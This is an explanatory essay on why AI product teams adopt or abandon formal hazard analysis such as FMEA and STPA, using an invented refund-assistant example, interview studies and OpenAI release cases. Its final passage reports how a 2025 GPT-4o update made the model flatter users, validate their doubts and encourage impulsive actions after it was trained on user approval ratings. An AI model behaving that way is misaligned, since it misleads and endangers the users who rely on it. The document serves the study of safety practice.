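# Why AI product teams adopt or abandon formal safety analysis: release pressure, agile work and company culture

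## What is formal safety analysis, and what does it ask of a team?

Formal safety analysis is a step-by-step method for finding how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Engineers write it out on paper or in a spreadsheet, preferably while the system is still being designed, and keep the result so that others can check and update it. Hazard analysis is the part that finds the dangers. Aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and medicine have long used such methods routinely, but teams that build products on AI models (chatbots, image generators, automated assistants) seldom use them.

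People who argue that AI product teams should do formal safety analysis most often suggest two methods. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part or step of a system can fail and ranks them. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to *FMEA*, a reference page from ASQ, the American quality-management society. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is much newer and grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard account. An STPA team looks for unsafe decisions and missing information between the parts of a system, which include people.

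A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, which can include a privacy breach or stolen money as well as injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. Deaths downwind are a loss, and they depend on the weather and the location of the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. The hazard is the release of radioactive material, which the engineers can do something about. Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, point out that a system may be in a hazardous state for weeks before a loss occurs, which gives people time to notice and correct it.

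A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers make a claim, such as "no customer can extract more than a set sum without a person's approval", break it into smaller claims and attach test results or design documents to each. FMEA and STPA produce the list of dangers that the argument has to cover, but not the argument itself.

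### FMEA: from the parts to the harm

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support assistant, a language model that chats with customers and can issue refunds up to a fixed sum without a person's approval. The shop and its numbers are invented.

An FMEA team first agrees on the boundary of the analysis, usually with a flowchart, and writes down the function of each part or step as a verb and a noun, such as "approve refund" or "look up order". For each function, the team brainstorms failure modes, which are ways the function could go wrong. ASQ regards this as the most important activity in the method. For each failure mode, the team records the effect on the customer or the business, the likely cause, and any existing check that might catch the failure. The team then scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Severity rises with the harm and occurrence with the frequency.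 The detection score confuses beginners because it rises as failures become harder to catch, from 1 when someone will almost certainly catch the failure in time to 10 when almost certainly no one will. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. One row of the shop's worksheet might look like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Approve refund |
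| Failure mode | Approves a refund for a purchase never made |
| Effect | The shop pays out money it does not owe |
| Cause | The assistant has only the customer's word that the order exists |
| Existing check | An accountant compares refunds with orders at the end of the month |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 |

The scores are illustrative, and a real team would argue over each one. Teams use tables that attach a word to every number. In the table in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applied FMEA to the fairness of remote testing, severity 6 is "significant", occurrence 5 is "low" and detection 7 is a "slight" chance of noticing. The team also needs a threshold above which it must act. ASQ uses 125 in its example of a line that packages tablets.

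At 210, the refund problem is well over that threshold, so the team adds an order lookup that requires the assistant to find the order in the shop's database before issuing a refund. The assistant still accepts false stories as often as it did, and a payment that slips through still costs as much. But the error is now more likely to be caught in time, so the detection score drops from 7 to 2 and the risk priority number falls to 6 × 5 × 2 = 60. The team records the new score and moves to the next row.

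Real worksheets look much the same. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Chinese hospital analysed the route tissue samples take from the operating theatre to the pathologist during surgery. An incomplete handover record, or a label that did not match the paperwork, scored highest at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. A wrong specimen name or body side got the maximum severity of 10 but scored only 280 overall, because staff thought it rarer. The hospital then introduced barcodes, a dedicated pathway and training, and the share of accurate handover records rose from 75.2% of 238 specimens to 99.2% of 247. This was a single hospital that changed several things at once, with no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the FMEA.

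The risk priority number deserves less trust than its precision suggests. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the scores only put things in order. The step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Twenty-four different combinations of scores give 60, including the shop's repaired refund check, a catastrophic failure (severity 10, occurrence 6) that someone will almost certainly catch, and a trivial one (severity 1, occurrence 6) that nobody will ever catch. The car industry's newer FMEA handbook, which Quality Magazine summarises, ranks failures by an "Action Priority" that depends on the combination of ratings.

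Shebl and colleagues also found that FMEA teams can overlook common failures. Two hospital teams ran FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, and neither listed a missed dose as a possible failure. When the researchers reviewed three years of incident reports, missed doses accounted for seven of the 22 relevant incidents, more than any other type. The numbers are small, but they illustrate how an FMEA based on brainstorming is limited to the failures its team thinks of.

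### STPA: from the harm to the decisions

An STPA team works in the opposite direction, and the method has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The shop's team might name two losses: the shop loses money (L-1), and customers lose money that the shop owes them (L-2). The hazards would be that the shop is sending a refund it doesn't owe (H-1), or failing to send one it does (H-2). Neither hazard mentions the assistant, the database or any other component, because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component this early makes people overlook less obvious causes. They also advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which doesn't explain what makes a condition unsafe.

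A **control structure** is a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. It is made up of loops, in which a controller takes control actions on a process and receives feedback about it. Between the feedback and the control actions is the controller's current picture of the situation, which STPA users call a process model. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) train newcomers by giving them a description of on-call engineering work and asking them to identify the controller, the process, the actions and the feedback.

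In the shop, the assistant controls refunds, and the order record is its feedback. A support manager sits above the assistant, writes its instructions, can switch off the refund tool and reads a weekly report. The company that supplies the language model also belongs in the diagram because it can replace the model, but it learns nothing about the shop's refunds unless somebody complains. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a fault. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, and feedback that goes to people with no power to act on it. The support manager, for example, may learn of a run of bad refunds up to a week late.

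To identify **unsafe control actions**, the team considers four types of unsafe behaviour for every control action and writes down the context that makes each one dangerous. For example, whether "issue a refund" is safe depends on the circumstances.

| Type | Example for the refund assistant | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The assistant issues no refund when the customer has returned faulty goods in time | H-2 |
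| The controller acts when it should not, or by the wrong amount | The assistant issues a refund when the customer has already had the money back | H-1 |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant issues a refund before the warehouse has checked the return | H-1 |
| The controller stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps a monthly credit running after the fault has gone | H-1 |

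The last type only makes sense for actions that have a duration, so it applies to a monthly credit but not a one-off refund. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but a team can still miss a context in which one of them applies.

The team then works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes, called **loss scenarios**. For example, the assistant might refund a customer who has already had the money back because the order database copies payment records from the checkout system only once an hour, as designed. A customer cancels an order on the website at 2:05, and the checkout returns the money at once. At 2:20 the customer opens the chat and asks for a refund. The assistant looks up the order and sees a payment but no refund. The request meets every rule, so the shop pays a second time.

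No part has failed. The lookup found the right order, the database was as fresh as its specification requires, and the assistant followed its instructions. But the record can be up to an hour old and doesn't show its age. This same lookup lowered the FMEA score to 60. Once the team has the scenario, the remedies are fairly obvious: it can put a time on each record, hold refunds for an hour, or have the payment system reject a second refund on the same order.

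The team must also look for cases in which the controller acts correctly but the action isn't carried out as intended, such as when the assistant issues a refund and the payment system drops it because the daily limit has been reached. Beginners tend to get stuck at this step. Thomas (2025) sets out a more formal procedure for it in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly so that reviewers can find the gaps.

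The loss of the Mars Polar Lander resembles the refund story. In Leveson and Thomas's account, sensors on the legs gave a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, draws the case as a control loop in which wrong feedback gave the software a wrong picture of the lander's state, so it issued a command that would have been right on the ground. The sensors behaved as engineers expected such sensors to behave, but nobody had written that behaviour into the software's requirements.

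Slides published by INCOSE, the systems-engineering society, sort such cases under two labels. FMEA also covers what is "unreliable but not unsafe", and STPA also covers what is "unsafe but not unreliable". This division is slightly too simple, because an FMEA team could write "order record out of date" into a row if someone present knew about the hourly copy. But the FMEA form prompts people to think about one part at a time, whereas the STPA loop has a slot for feedback that somebody has to fill in.

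In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on an AI tool that generates images from text. For the stage that prepares training data, the FMEA identified 22 failure modes and the STPA 22 unsafe control actions, many of which overlapped. Both lists included a filter for non-English text that also removes newly coined English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only the STPA found that the staff responsible for fairness and harm might give the product team their filtering requirements too late. The researchers did the analysis themselves, none of them had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and they present the work as a proof of concept. It is still one of the few studies that apply both methods to the same AI system.

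STPA is a worst-case method without probabilities, so its users end up with a long, unranked list of scenarios that are all, formally, worth preventing. In *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), who use the method at Google, add a step in which the team places each remedy on a grid of effort against impact.

### How AI product teams work

Most software teams practise some form of agile development. They build in short cycles called sprints, often two weeks long, and work from a changing list of tasks, called the backlog, instead of a fixed design. A product manager orders the backlog by value, the team takes the top items into the sprint, and at the end it shows working software to whoever asked for it. The product manager then reorders the backlog based on what people learned. Plans beyond the next few weeks are deliberately loose because early guesses about what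 customers want are usually wrong.

The shop's assistant would have grown this way. In one sprint it answers questions about delivery times, a few sprints later it can look up orders, and by the summer it can issue refunds, because customers kept asking for them and support staff were tired of passing on refund requests. Each task was small and sensible, and no one ever set out to design a system that pays out money based on a conversation.

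Continuous delivery is the companion practice for releases, in which the team releases small changes often, sometimes several times a day. Every change goes through automated tests, then to a small share of users, perhaps one in a hundred, and then to more while engineers watch the error rates. If something looks wrong, they roll back to the previous version. A release gate is a check that a product or model must pass before release, and under continuous delivery most gates are automatic.

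Gradual rollout is itself a safety practice, and a good one for faults that show quickly. Klein and colleagues draw it as a control loop in which the on-duty engineer is the controller, the rollback is the control action, and the feedback consists of response errors, the rollout timeline and customer complaints. The diagram also shows that a gradual rollout will miss faults that don't appear in this feedback. For example, a refund sent twice produces no error message, and the customer who gets it is unlikely to complain.

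AI products add other parts around the model: written instructions, data that the product fetches, tools that the model can call, and filters. Rismani and colleagues found that public image generators often combine at least three models: one that screens the request, one that draws the picture and one that screens the result. Teams test such products by running sample inputs and grading the outputs, because no one can work out the model's behaviour from its code. The model may also change. A team may retrain it on fresh data or, if the team rents the model, the supplier may replace it with a new version.

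The shop's software can fail to distinguish a replacement model from the old one, because requests and answers keep the same format. Leveson and Thomas describe the aircraft version of this problem, which they take from two specialists at the US aviation regulator. One system on an aircraft sends the others a signal meaning "flaps extended". If its designers start computing that signal from the position of the pilot's lever instead of from the flaps themselves, the signal's meaning changes but the interface document doesn't show it. The designers cannot judge the effects of the change, because only those who use the signal know what they use it for. A supplier that swaps the shop's language model is in much the same position, because it has no way of knowing that the new model interprets "I'd like my money back" a little more generously than the old one did.

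### What the methods demand

Set against this way of working, FMEA and STPA both require things that an agile AI team does not have lying around.

The most basic requirement is a description of the whole system. An agile team has code, tickets and perhaps some diagrams of its own part, but only someone who can see the checkout, the hourly copy, the assistant and the payment system together could notice the double refund. Producing that description is most of the work. Leveson and Thomas report that on typical industry projects people spend most of their hours learning how the system works, and comparatively few on STPA itself. Rismani and colleagues had to interview eight developers and evaluators and hold workshops with 15 artists before they could begin.

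The analysis also takes time, and according to ASQ and the handbook it is most useful before building, while the design is still easy to change. Estimates of the hours vary a lot with the size of the system. Rismani and colleagues needed 10 to 12 hours to apply either method to one stage of the image tool. In a factory project from the handbook, an eight-person team spent about 300 person-hours over three weeks on a highly automated manufacturing process, nearly a third of their working time. Leveson and Thomas also relay reports that STPA takes a hundredth or a thousandth of the effort of older methods, but concede that they have little carefully collected data. The image-tool study does not support a gap of that size, since both methods took about equally long. For a small team working in two-week sprints, even 10 to 12 hours would displace other work on the backlog, and there is some evidence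 on whether the analysis can be split across sprints.

Both methods also need people with several kinds of expertise to work together. ASQ's usual FMEA team draws on design, testing, maintenance, purchasing, sales and customer service, and the Chinese hospital's had nurses, a surgeon, a pathology technologist and an IT engineer. For the refund assistant, a database engineer knows about the hourly copy, a support agent knows that people cancel on the website and then open the chat to make sure, and someone in finance knows what happens to duplicate payments. An ordinary product team has engineers, a designer and a product manager, and borrowing the others is not easy. Shebl and colleagues report that 14 of the 70 hospital staff invited to the antibiotic FMEAs took part. Learning the method is a smaller problem, since Leveson and Thomas find that professionals can start on STPA after a few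 days' training and that one experienced facilitator can guide the rest. They warn that a system's designers sometimes become defensive and insist that a scenario is impossible, and they recommend testers, who enjoy finding faults.

Last, someone must be able to act on the result. The best fix for the double refund is a rule in the payment system, which the assistant's team does not own. The team can file a request, which then competes in another team's backlog with work that customers are waiting for. Unless a manager with authority over both teams gives the rule priority, the shop will keep paying refunds twice even though the team has found the fault.

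## Do AI product teams use formal safety analysis, and what stops them?

Few AI product teams seem to use formal safety analysis, though the evidence comes mostly from interviews and none of the researchers below tried to count how many do. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that developers of products with machine learning in them rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, because the methods need experienced specialists and a lot of labour. Theirs is a position paper arguing for partial automation, and the claim doesn't rest on a survey. The interviews give a better idea of what teams do and why.

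### What teams do instead

Several of the researchers who tried both methods on an image generator had earlier asked people in the industry how they looked for harm. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports 30 interviews at six companies, four of them large multinationals, from June to August 2022. Eleven interviewees were researchers, nine advised or reviewed product teams, eight were managers and two were engineers. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, so they were the people in these companies most likely to know if anyone was using a formal method.

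They mostly described harm mapping, in which someone reads up on similar technologies, imagines best and worst cases and works through a list of in-house questions, alone or with colleagues from other disciplines. For the shop's refund assistant, this might well produce useful findings such as "customers may not get money they are owed" and "people who write poor English may get worse service". But the exercise doesn't require anyone to trace where the assistant's information comes from, so the team would probably miss the hourly copy of the payment records.

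Engineers also test the model for accuracy, as they would test any software. They run additional tests for harm, which one engineer called "bespoke for every project". After launch, the interviewees had no rigorous way of finding harms and mostly heard about them from users, journalists or outside auditors.

People at four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews. Where review is optional, some teams use it more than others. The reviewers usually sit outside the product team, and whether their recommendations are carried out depends on the team's priorities and spare capacity. Some fixes would take months or years. The companies also had no shared definition of the problems they were looking for. Some interviewees looked for harm to users, others for breaches of the company's published principles or of human rights. A product manager remarked that sociologists think in terms of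 harm and engineers in terms of failure. An STPA team has to settle this at the start, when it agrees on which losses to prevent.

In half-hour interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked eight people specifically about hazard analysis: four in industry, three consultants and a university teacher. Only one described a formal process whose results the company tracked, and staff there found it hard to keep up with a product that changed all the time. Some of the others could name a method, but they kept the results in spreadsheets, which somebody has to update by hand and which give little help in tracing a hazard to the part of the system it concerns. One interviewee's company knew about specialist software but wouldn't pay for it, and the interviewee also thought the software was clunky.

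### Four obstacles

Rismani and colleagues group their interviewees' complaints under incentives, resources, missing people and uncertainty.

The most pointed comments were about incentives. Companies judge product teams on launches and research teams on published papers, and risk work slows down both. An ethics analyst found it hard to get product teams to fix anything because "they just want to launch the product". Responsibility was also unclear. A product manager could not say whether the research team or the product managers should check that a set of test data was representative, and the people who assess a component often have no power to change it. Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees reported much the same, except that companies in regulated fields such as aerospace and finance do the analysis because they have to comply with standards. One interviewee had worked at a company that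 rewarded employees for identifying risks. They could submit a paper on a possible failure, and the author got a bonus if the failure later happened.

Time and data ran short together. To test a model for harm, somebody has to build the test set, and a research manager described having a month to think up every keyword that might make a model go wrong. (Deadlines and shortened testing get a section of their own.)

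The people who know how a product could hurt someone are seldom on the team that builds it. Finding them, explaining the project and getting their help takes time that nobody has scheduled. Some teams also exclude their own members. One person interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues described a designer whose teammates kept him out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers held back details from the safety team because they thought it wasn't technical enough. Either habit would spoil an STPA, because the person drawing the control structure relies on what others tell them.

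Uncertainty is the obstacle that most directly affects the formal methods. A new kind of product has no accident record, and one research scientist said that for some serious concerns nobody knows whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%. An FMEA team would still have to rate that likelihood from 1 to 10. Another scientist found it very difficult, even in ordinary review work, "to get people to write down a model of the entire system". An STPA is more demanding than such a review and starts with that kind of model.

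### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

In the second half of each interview, Rismani and colleagues spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. They alternated which method came first. After each explanation, they spent ten minutes asking how the interviewee would use the method on a system they had already assessed.

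People liked the structure of both methods. They saw FMEA's ordered steps as a tidier version of the foresight exercises they already ran. They liked that an STPA team starts with the people affected and what those people could lose, and one manager thought a control structure would help limit a discussion that otherwise keeps growing. Several said they would want to use either method early in development, when they could still influence the design.

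Their doubts were more specific. FMEA has no obvious place for how people use a product, so the analyst would have to supply that knowledge. Interviewees also couldn't see how to list the functions of a large model, whose abilities aren't clearly separated inside it. And they asked how either method would work on a system with no defined use, such as a general text or image generator. That objection is serious for the company that makes the model, but much less so for a team like the shop's, whose assistant has a narrow job and a known set of tools.

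One product manager thought the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" and change people's roles over time. The manager said incentives would also have to change dramatically if engineers were to assess risks themselves. Others expected STPA to be the harder method to introduce because it needs more coordination between teams and its vocabulary was new to them. A research scientist explained that people like to think linearly, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, so that they can intervene at one point, but an STPA analyst has to consider all the connections at once. Interviewees wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before exploring it, which slows adoption because somebody in the industry has to try it first.

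The interviewees had no training in safety engineering, and they gave their opinions to the same researchers who had just presented the methods. People tend to be polite in that position, so their praise probably deserves less weight than their objections.

### Writing hazards down

Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and eight agreed to be interviewed, fewer than the researchers had expected. Two people asked to see the questions beforehand so that they could get approval to talk. The researchers suspect that the subject puts people off because knowing about a risk can make a company liable for it. Interviewees reported that organisations had avoided looking for hazards for the same reason.

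A formal method would make this worse because it creates a written record. Suppose the shop's team writes down that the assistant may fail to refund customers who return faulty goods, and the fix then sits in the backlog for a year. If customers sue, that line in the spreadsheet is evidence that the shop knew, whereas an informal conversation would have left no record. But an individual employee may be safer with a recognised procedure to point to. A programme manager told Rismani and colleagues that teams were deciding for themselves what was fair enough, and worrying: "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Eight interviews can't show how common the fear is at company level, and some of the 29 who didn't take part were presumably just busy.

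The closest these interviews come to a test of adoption is the case of someone who devised a new hazard analysis method and tried to introduce it at a company. The company appreciated the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated to do efficiently within the team's timeline. Martelaro and colleagues give no further details, so it is unclear whether the method was clumsy or the timeline unreasonable. A consultant described a client that had trouble training and supporting its staff in STPA. Another interviewee said the work never ended, because the team had to start again as soon as it finished reviewing a system. The university teacher taught students fault tree analysis, in which engineers work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, but saw no sign that they used it afterwards.

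### What has changed since 2023

These interviews are four years old, and companies have hired a lot of people since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overall picture. It reviews 161 studies involving people who work in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The review covers responsible AI work, meaning companies' work on fairness, privacy, transparency and harm.

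In studies from before 2023, responsible AI work is typically done by one motivated person who improvises. Some developers found bias in their models by chance, and others began checking for it after an informal chat at work. More recent studies describe specialist engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts with defined duties, along with in-house testing procedures, compulsory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, documenting a model's evaluation well now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which goes a small way towards addressing the complaint about incentives. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they reported that the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously.

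More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 find that staff lack the knowledge or training to do it well, and more than 100 find that the available guidance is too general for the product at hand. Existing tools mostly help people evaluate a model's output and do little to help with earlier decisions, such as how to define the problem or which data to use. A hazard analysis would cover many of those earlier decisions. Startups fare worse than large companies. Their staff often recognise that the checks matter, but startups have no dedicated team to do them, and the pressure to survive leaves little room for them.

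The figure of 120 is only a count of papers that mention the problem, and it gives papers from 2019 the same weight as papers from 2025. Asking people about their challenges also makes them more likely to report problems. However, studies from 2024 and 2025 still report low priority, so the new posts and procedures have not ended the complaint.

Almost all the evidence in the review comes from what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants, while 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops. Researchers observed people at work in three papers, and only two papers included a controlled experiment. These accounts can show why people think they skip an analysis, but not whether a team that did one would have shipped a safer product than a similar team that didn't.

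The participants are also mainly Western. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia. For the United States, Deng and colleagues give about 80% of papers in one place and 38% in another, though both figures make it the largest group. This Western skew may affect the reasons people give. In one study comparing the United States and China, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful that it would narrow income gaps between regions. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

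The larger problem is that the review barely covers hazard analysis. Its three detailed cases are fairness testing, making models explainable, and documentation. The organisational obstacles probably apply to hazard analysis too, because it also takes time from people whose managers want a launch. The knowledge obstacles apply less well, because someone who misuses a fairness toolkit often doesn't understand the statistics behind it, whereas an STPA beginner needs to know how the company's systems fit together.

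### Newer studies of hazard analysis itself

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to the shop's situation in *The Perils of Agency*. They interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who build AI agents, products in which a language model uses tools and takes actions for the user. Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram, a simple formal method from other hazardous industries. The risk goes in the middle, and the developer adds its possible causes and measures to prevent them, and its possible consequences and measures to limit them. For the shop, the risk would be "refunds money it does not owe". One cause would be "order record up to an hour old", and "payment system rejects a second refund" would be a preventive measure. The accountant's monthly comparison would limit the damage.

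The developers drew their bow-tie diagrams as one task in an interview of about an hour, which is some evidence that structured analysis isn't always too slow. But each of them diagrammed a risk that their team had already tried to reduce, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers introduced the bow-tie to draw out what safeguards people used, so the exercise isn't evidence that the teams do this kind of analysis on their own.

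Lee and colleagues counted how many of the 35 developers raised each difficulty.

| Difficulty in dealing with risks | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards add engineering work, before and after release | 22 |
| Safeguards built on AI behave inconsistently themselves | 17 |
| The risk belongs to another team or outside one's own job | 15 |
| The field is too new to have mature safeguards | 13 |
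| Safeguards make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business priorities come first | 10 |
| No good way to assess the risk | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

Time pressure came up least often, which is surprising given how much Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees emphasised it. This is only weak evidence that deadlines matter less than people think, because the counts record who raised a subject, not how much it mattered, and engineering work, which is counted separately, also takes time. It is more informative that 15 people pointed to someone else's responsibility. One said "I'm the tech guy" and saw regulatory matters as the organisation's concern. Another developer's agent relied on a tool whose owners had introduced a security weakness. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to work around it. The shop's assistant team would face the same problem with its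 request for a new rule in the payment system.

The developers gave most attention to risks that threatened the product: poor performance, failures in live use, users abandoning it, or trouble with regulators. This suggests that the shop's team would deal quickly with refunds the shop doesn't owe but be slower about refunds it wrongly withholds, unless customers complained loudly. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, but nine developers said agents were too new for established practices or expertise to exist, and one reported having "zero resources available". These findings come from one company, and from developers who had already worked on risks and so are probably more careful than average. But they also come from people who build the products, which makes them a useful check on the interviews by Rismani and colleagues, whose 30 interviewees included only two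 engineers.

In other recent work, researchers have led hazard analyses at real organisations. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, looked for unfairness in hiring at a machinery company and a public university, neither of which was building an AI product. They adapted an early-stage method in which analysts list hazards with their causes, severity and likelihood. They found hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements of a hiring process. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the proposed remedies were appropriate, but warned that circumstances in the organisation might prevent their use.

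Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a system that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps work for AI with some adaptation, and noted that there was little empirical work on analysing whole AI systems. For the insulin case, the lead researcher met two of the algorithm's researchers every month for eight months. In all of these studies, outsiders learned the method, made the time and gathered the information, which company staff say they can't do. The studies therefore show that the analysis can be done, but not whether a product team would do it.

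The two interview studies from 2022 differ over what should change first. Martelaro and colleagues conclude that teams rarely use formal processes mainly because the existing ones don't suit their needs, and they planned to design better tools. Rismani and colleagues expect the organisational problems to persist whatever method a company uses. Later evidence partly supports Rismani and colleagues, since companies have adopted many more toolkits, checklists and templates, but their staff still report that the work comes second to other priorities. However, hardly any of those tools were for hazard analysis, so a quick method that fits into a team's week remains largely untested.

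### The companies that make the models

Deng and colleagues single out the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, as understudied. Outsiders can examine these companies' published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a typical company could raise its score considerably by adopting commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

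The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already thought of. Their frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The scores measure what companies had promised in writing as of late 2025, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. A strict scorer will also mark down any document written to leave the company flexibility.

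Even so, the low score for unknown risks matters, because companies build safety cases on whatever list of dangers they have. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method for finding hazards, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. It proposes using STPA, which starts with the worst potential losses and extends the analysis from there.

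## How does release pressure change safety work?

Release pressure is pressure from deadlines, rivals and performance targets to ship by a given date. The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed raised time pressure less often than any other difficulty, possibly because a deadline seldom makes anyone cancel safety work. It mostly changes the order of the work, and whatever people leave until last gets the time that remains.

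### From a fixed date to an accepted risk

Suppose the shop wants to put a newer language model behind its refund assistant before the Christmas rush. In July the managers choose 16 November, because they have to book advertising and tell the support team how many temporary staff to hire. Nobody has planned any safety work at this point. When the assistant's team gets round to it, they count back from 16 November and set aside 20 working days between the new model's arrival and the launch. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

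The model arrives 12 working days late. The shop has already paid for the advertising, so the date holds and eight days remain.

| Task | Days planned | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the control structure and work out how refunds could go wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Write test conversations for the dangers found | 4 | 0 |
| Run the tests and grade the answers | 3 | 3 |
| Fix what the tests turn up | 5 | 3 |
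| Test again | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

The whole delay falls on the safety work because it comes last, but the first two tasks don't need the new model. The team could have drawn the control structure in August, using the old assistant, and written the test conversations while they waited. That would have left 11 days of work to fit into eight, a shortfall of three days instead of 12. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting early because designs are easier to change then, but for a team with a fixed date, protection against late deliveries may matter just as much. A team can easily miss this if it thinks of safety work as checking a finished product, and in August the people who would do the analysis are probably busy building something else.

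Problems found late are also harder to fix. On the sixth of the eight days, a tester might happen to find the double refund, in which the assistant pays a customer who has already been refunded. The payment team could have planned a fix in July, but in November it would have to change a live payment system days before its busiest month and then test it again. So the product team instead adds a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to ask customers whether they have already cancelled on the website. This takes ten minutes but relies entirely on the customer's word.

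Meanwhile, the team runs only the tests it already has, an old set of conversations about delivery times and rude customers. The new model passes 98% of them, and the team puts that figure in the launch document. The figure is accurate, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles refunds, because hardly any of the conversations involve one.

The product manager then has to decide whether to launch. Companies tend to judge product teams on launches, according to the interviews in the previous section, so the manager has a personal stake in the date. Postponing would waste £40,000 of advertising. Nobody knows what the double refund would cost, because the team dropped the task that included estimating it. If there are two duplicate refunds of £60 a day, the shop loses £3,600 a month, and it is clearly better to launch now and fix the fault in January. But if news of the fault spreads and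 200 people a day claim a second refund, the shop loses £12,000 a day and would have saved money by postponing. The manager approves the launch without knowing which estimate is closer.

Launching with a known risk can therefore be sensible. Release pressure does harm by depriving managers of the information they need to tell a sensible risk from a foolish one.

### Three cases at OpenAI

The best-known examples come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They involve model testing, which is narrower than hazard analysis, and none includes every step of the shop's story.

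GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is the clearest case of the launch date coming first. The Washington Post reported that July, citing people familiar with the matter, that leaders had set the date and invited staff to a launch party before safety testing began, and that the team that checks for catastrophic risks then had to compress its tests into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts can be true, because a team can complete every planned test in a week without having time to consider whether more tests are needed.

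In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, instead of the months they once had. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, and one person who worked on it told the paper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

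OpenAI's answer has some merit, because calendar time is a poor measure of testing. A computer can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight. But people have to think of the questions first, and the tester's remark about the two months concerns discoveries that took people a while to make. Automation speeds up the work in the third row of the shop's table much more than the work in the first. OpenAI has also planned for faster releases. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the release rules that the company revised the same month provide for automated tests that can keep up with frequent model updates, supplemented by in-depth reviews.

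The third case is the best documented because OpenAI itself described it in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

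The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal. This taught the model to produce answers people approved of, and people sometimes approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

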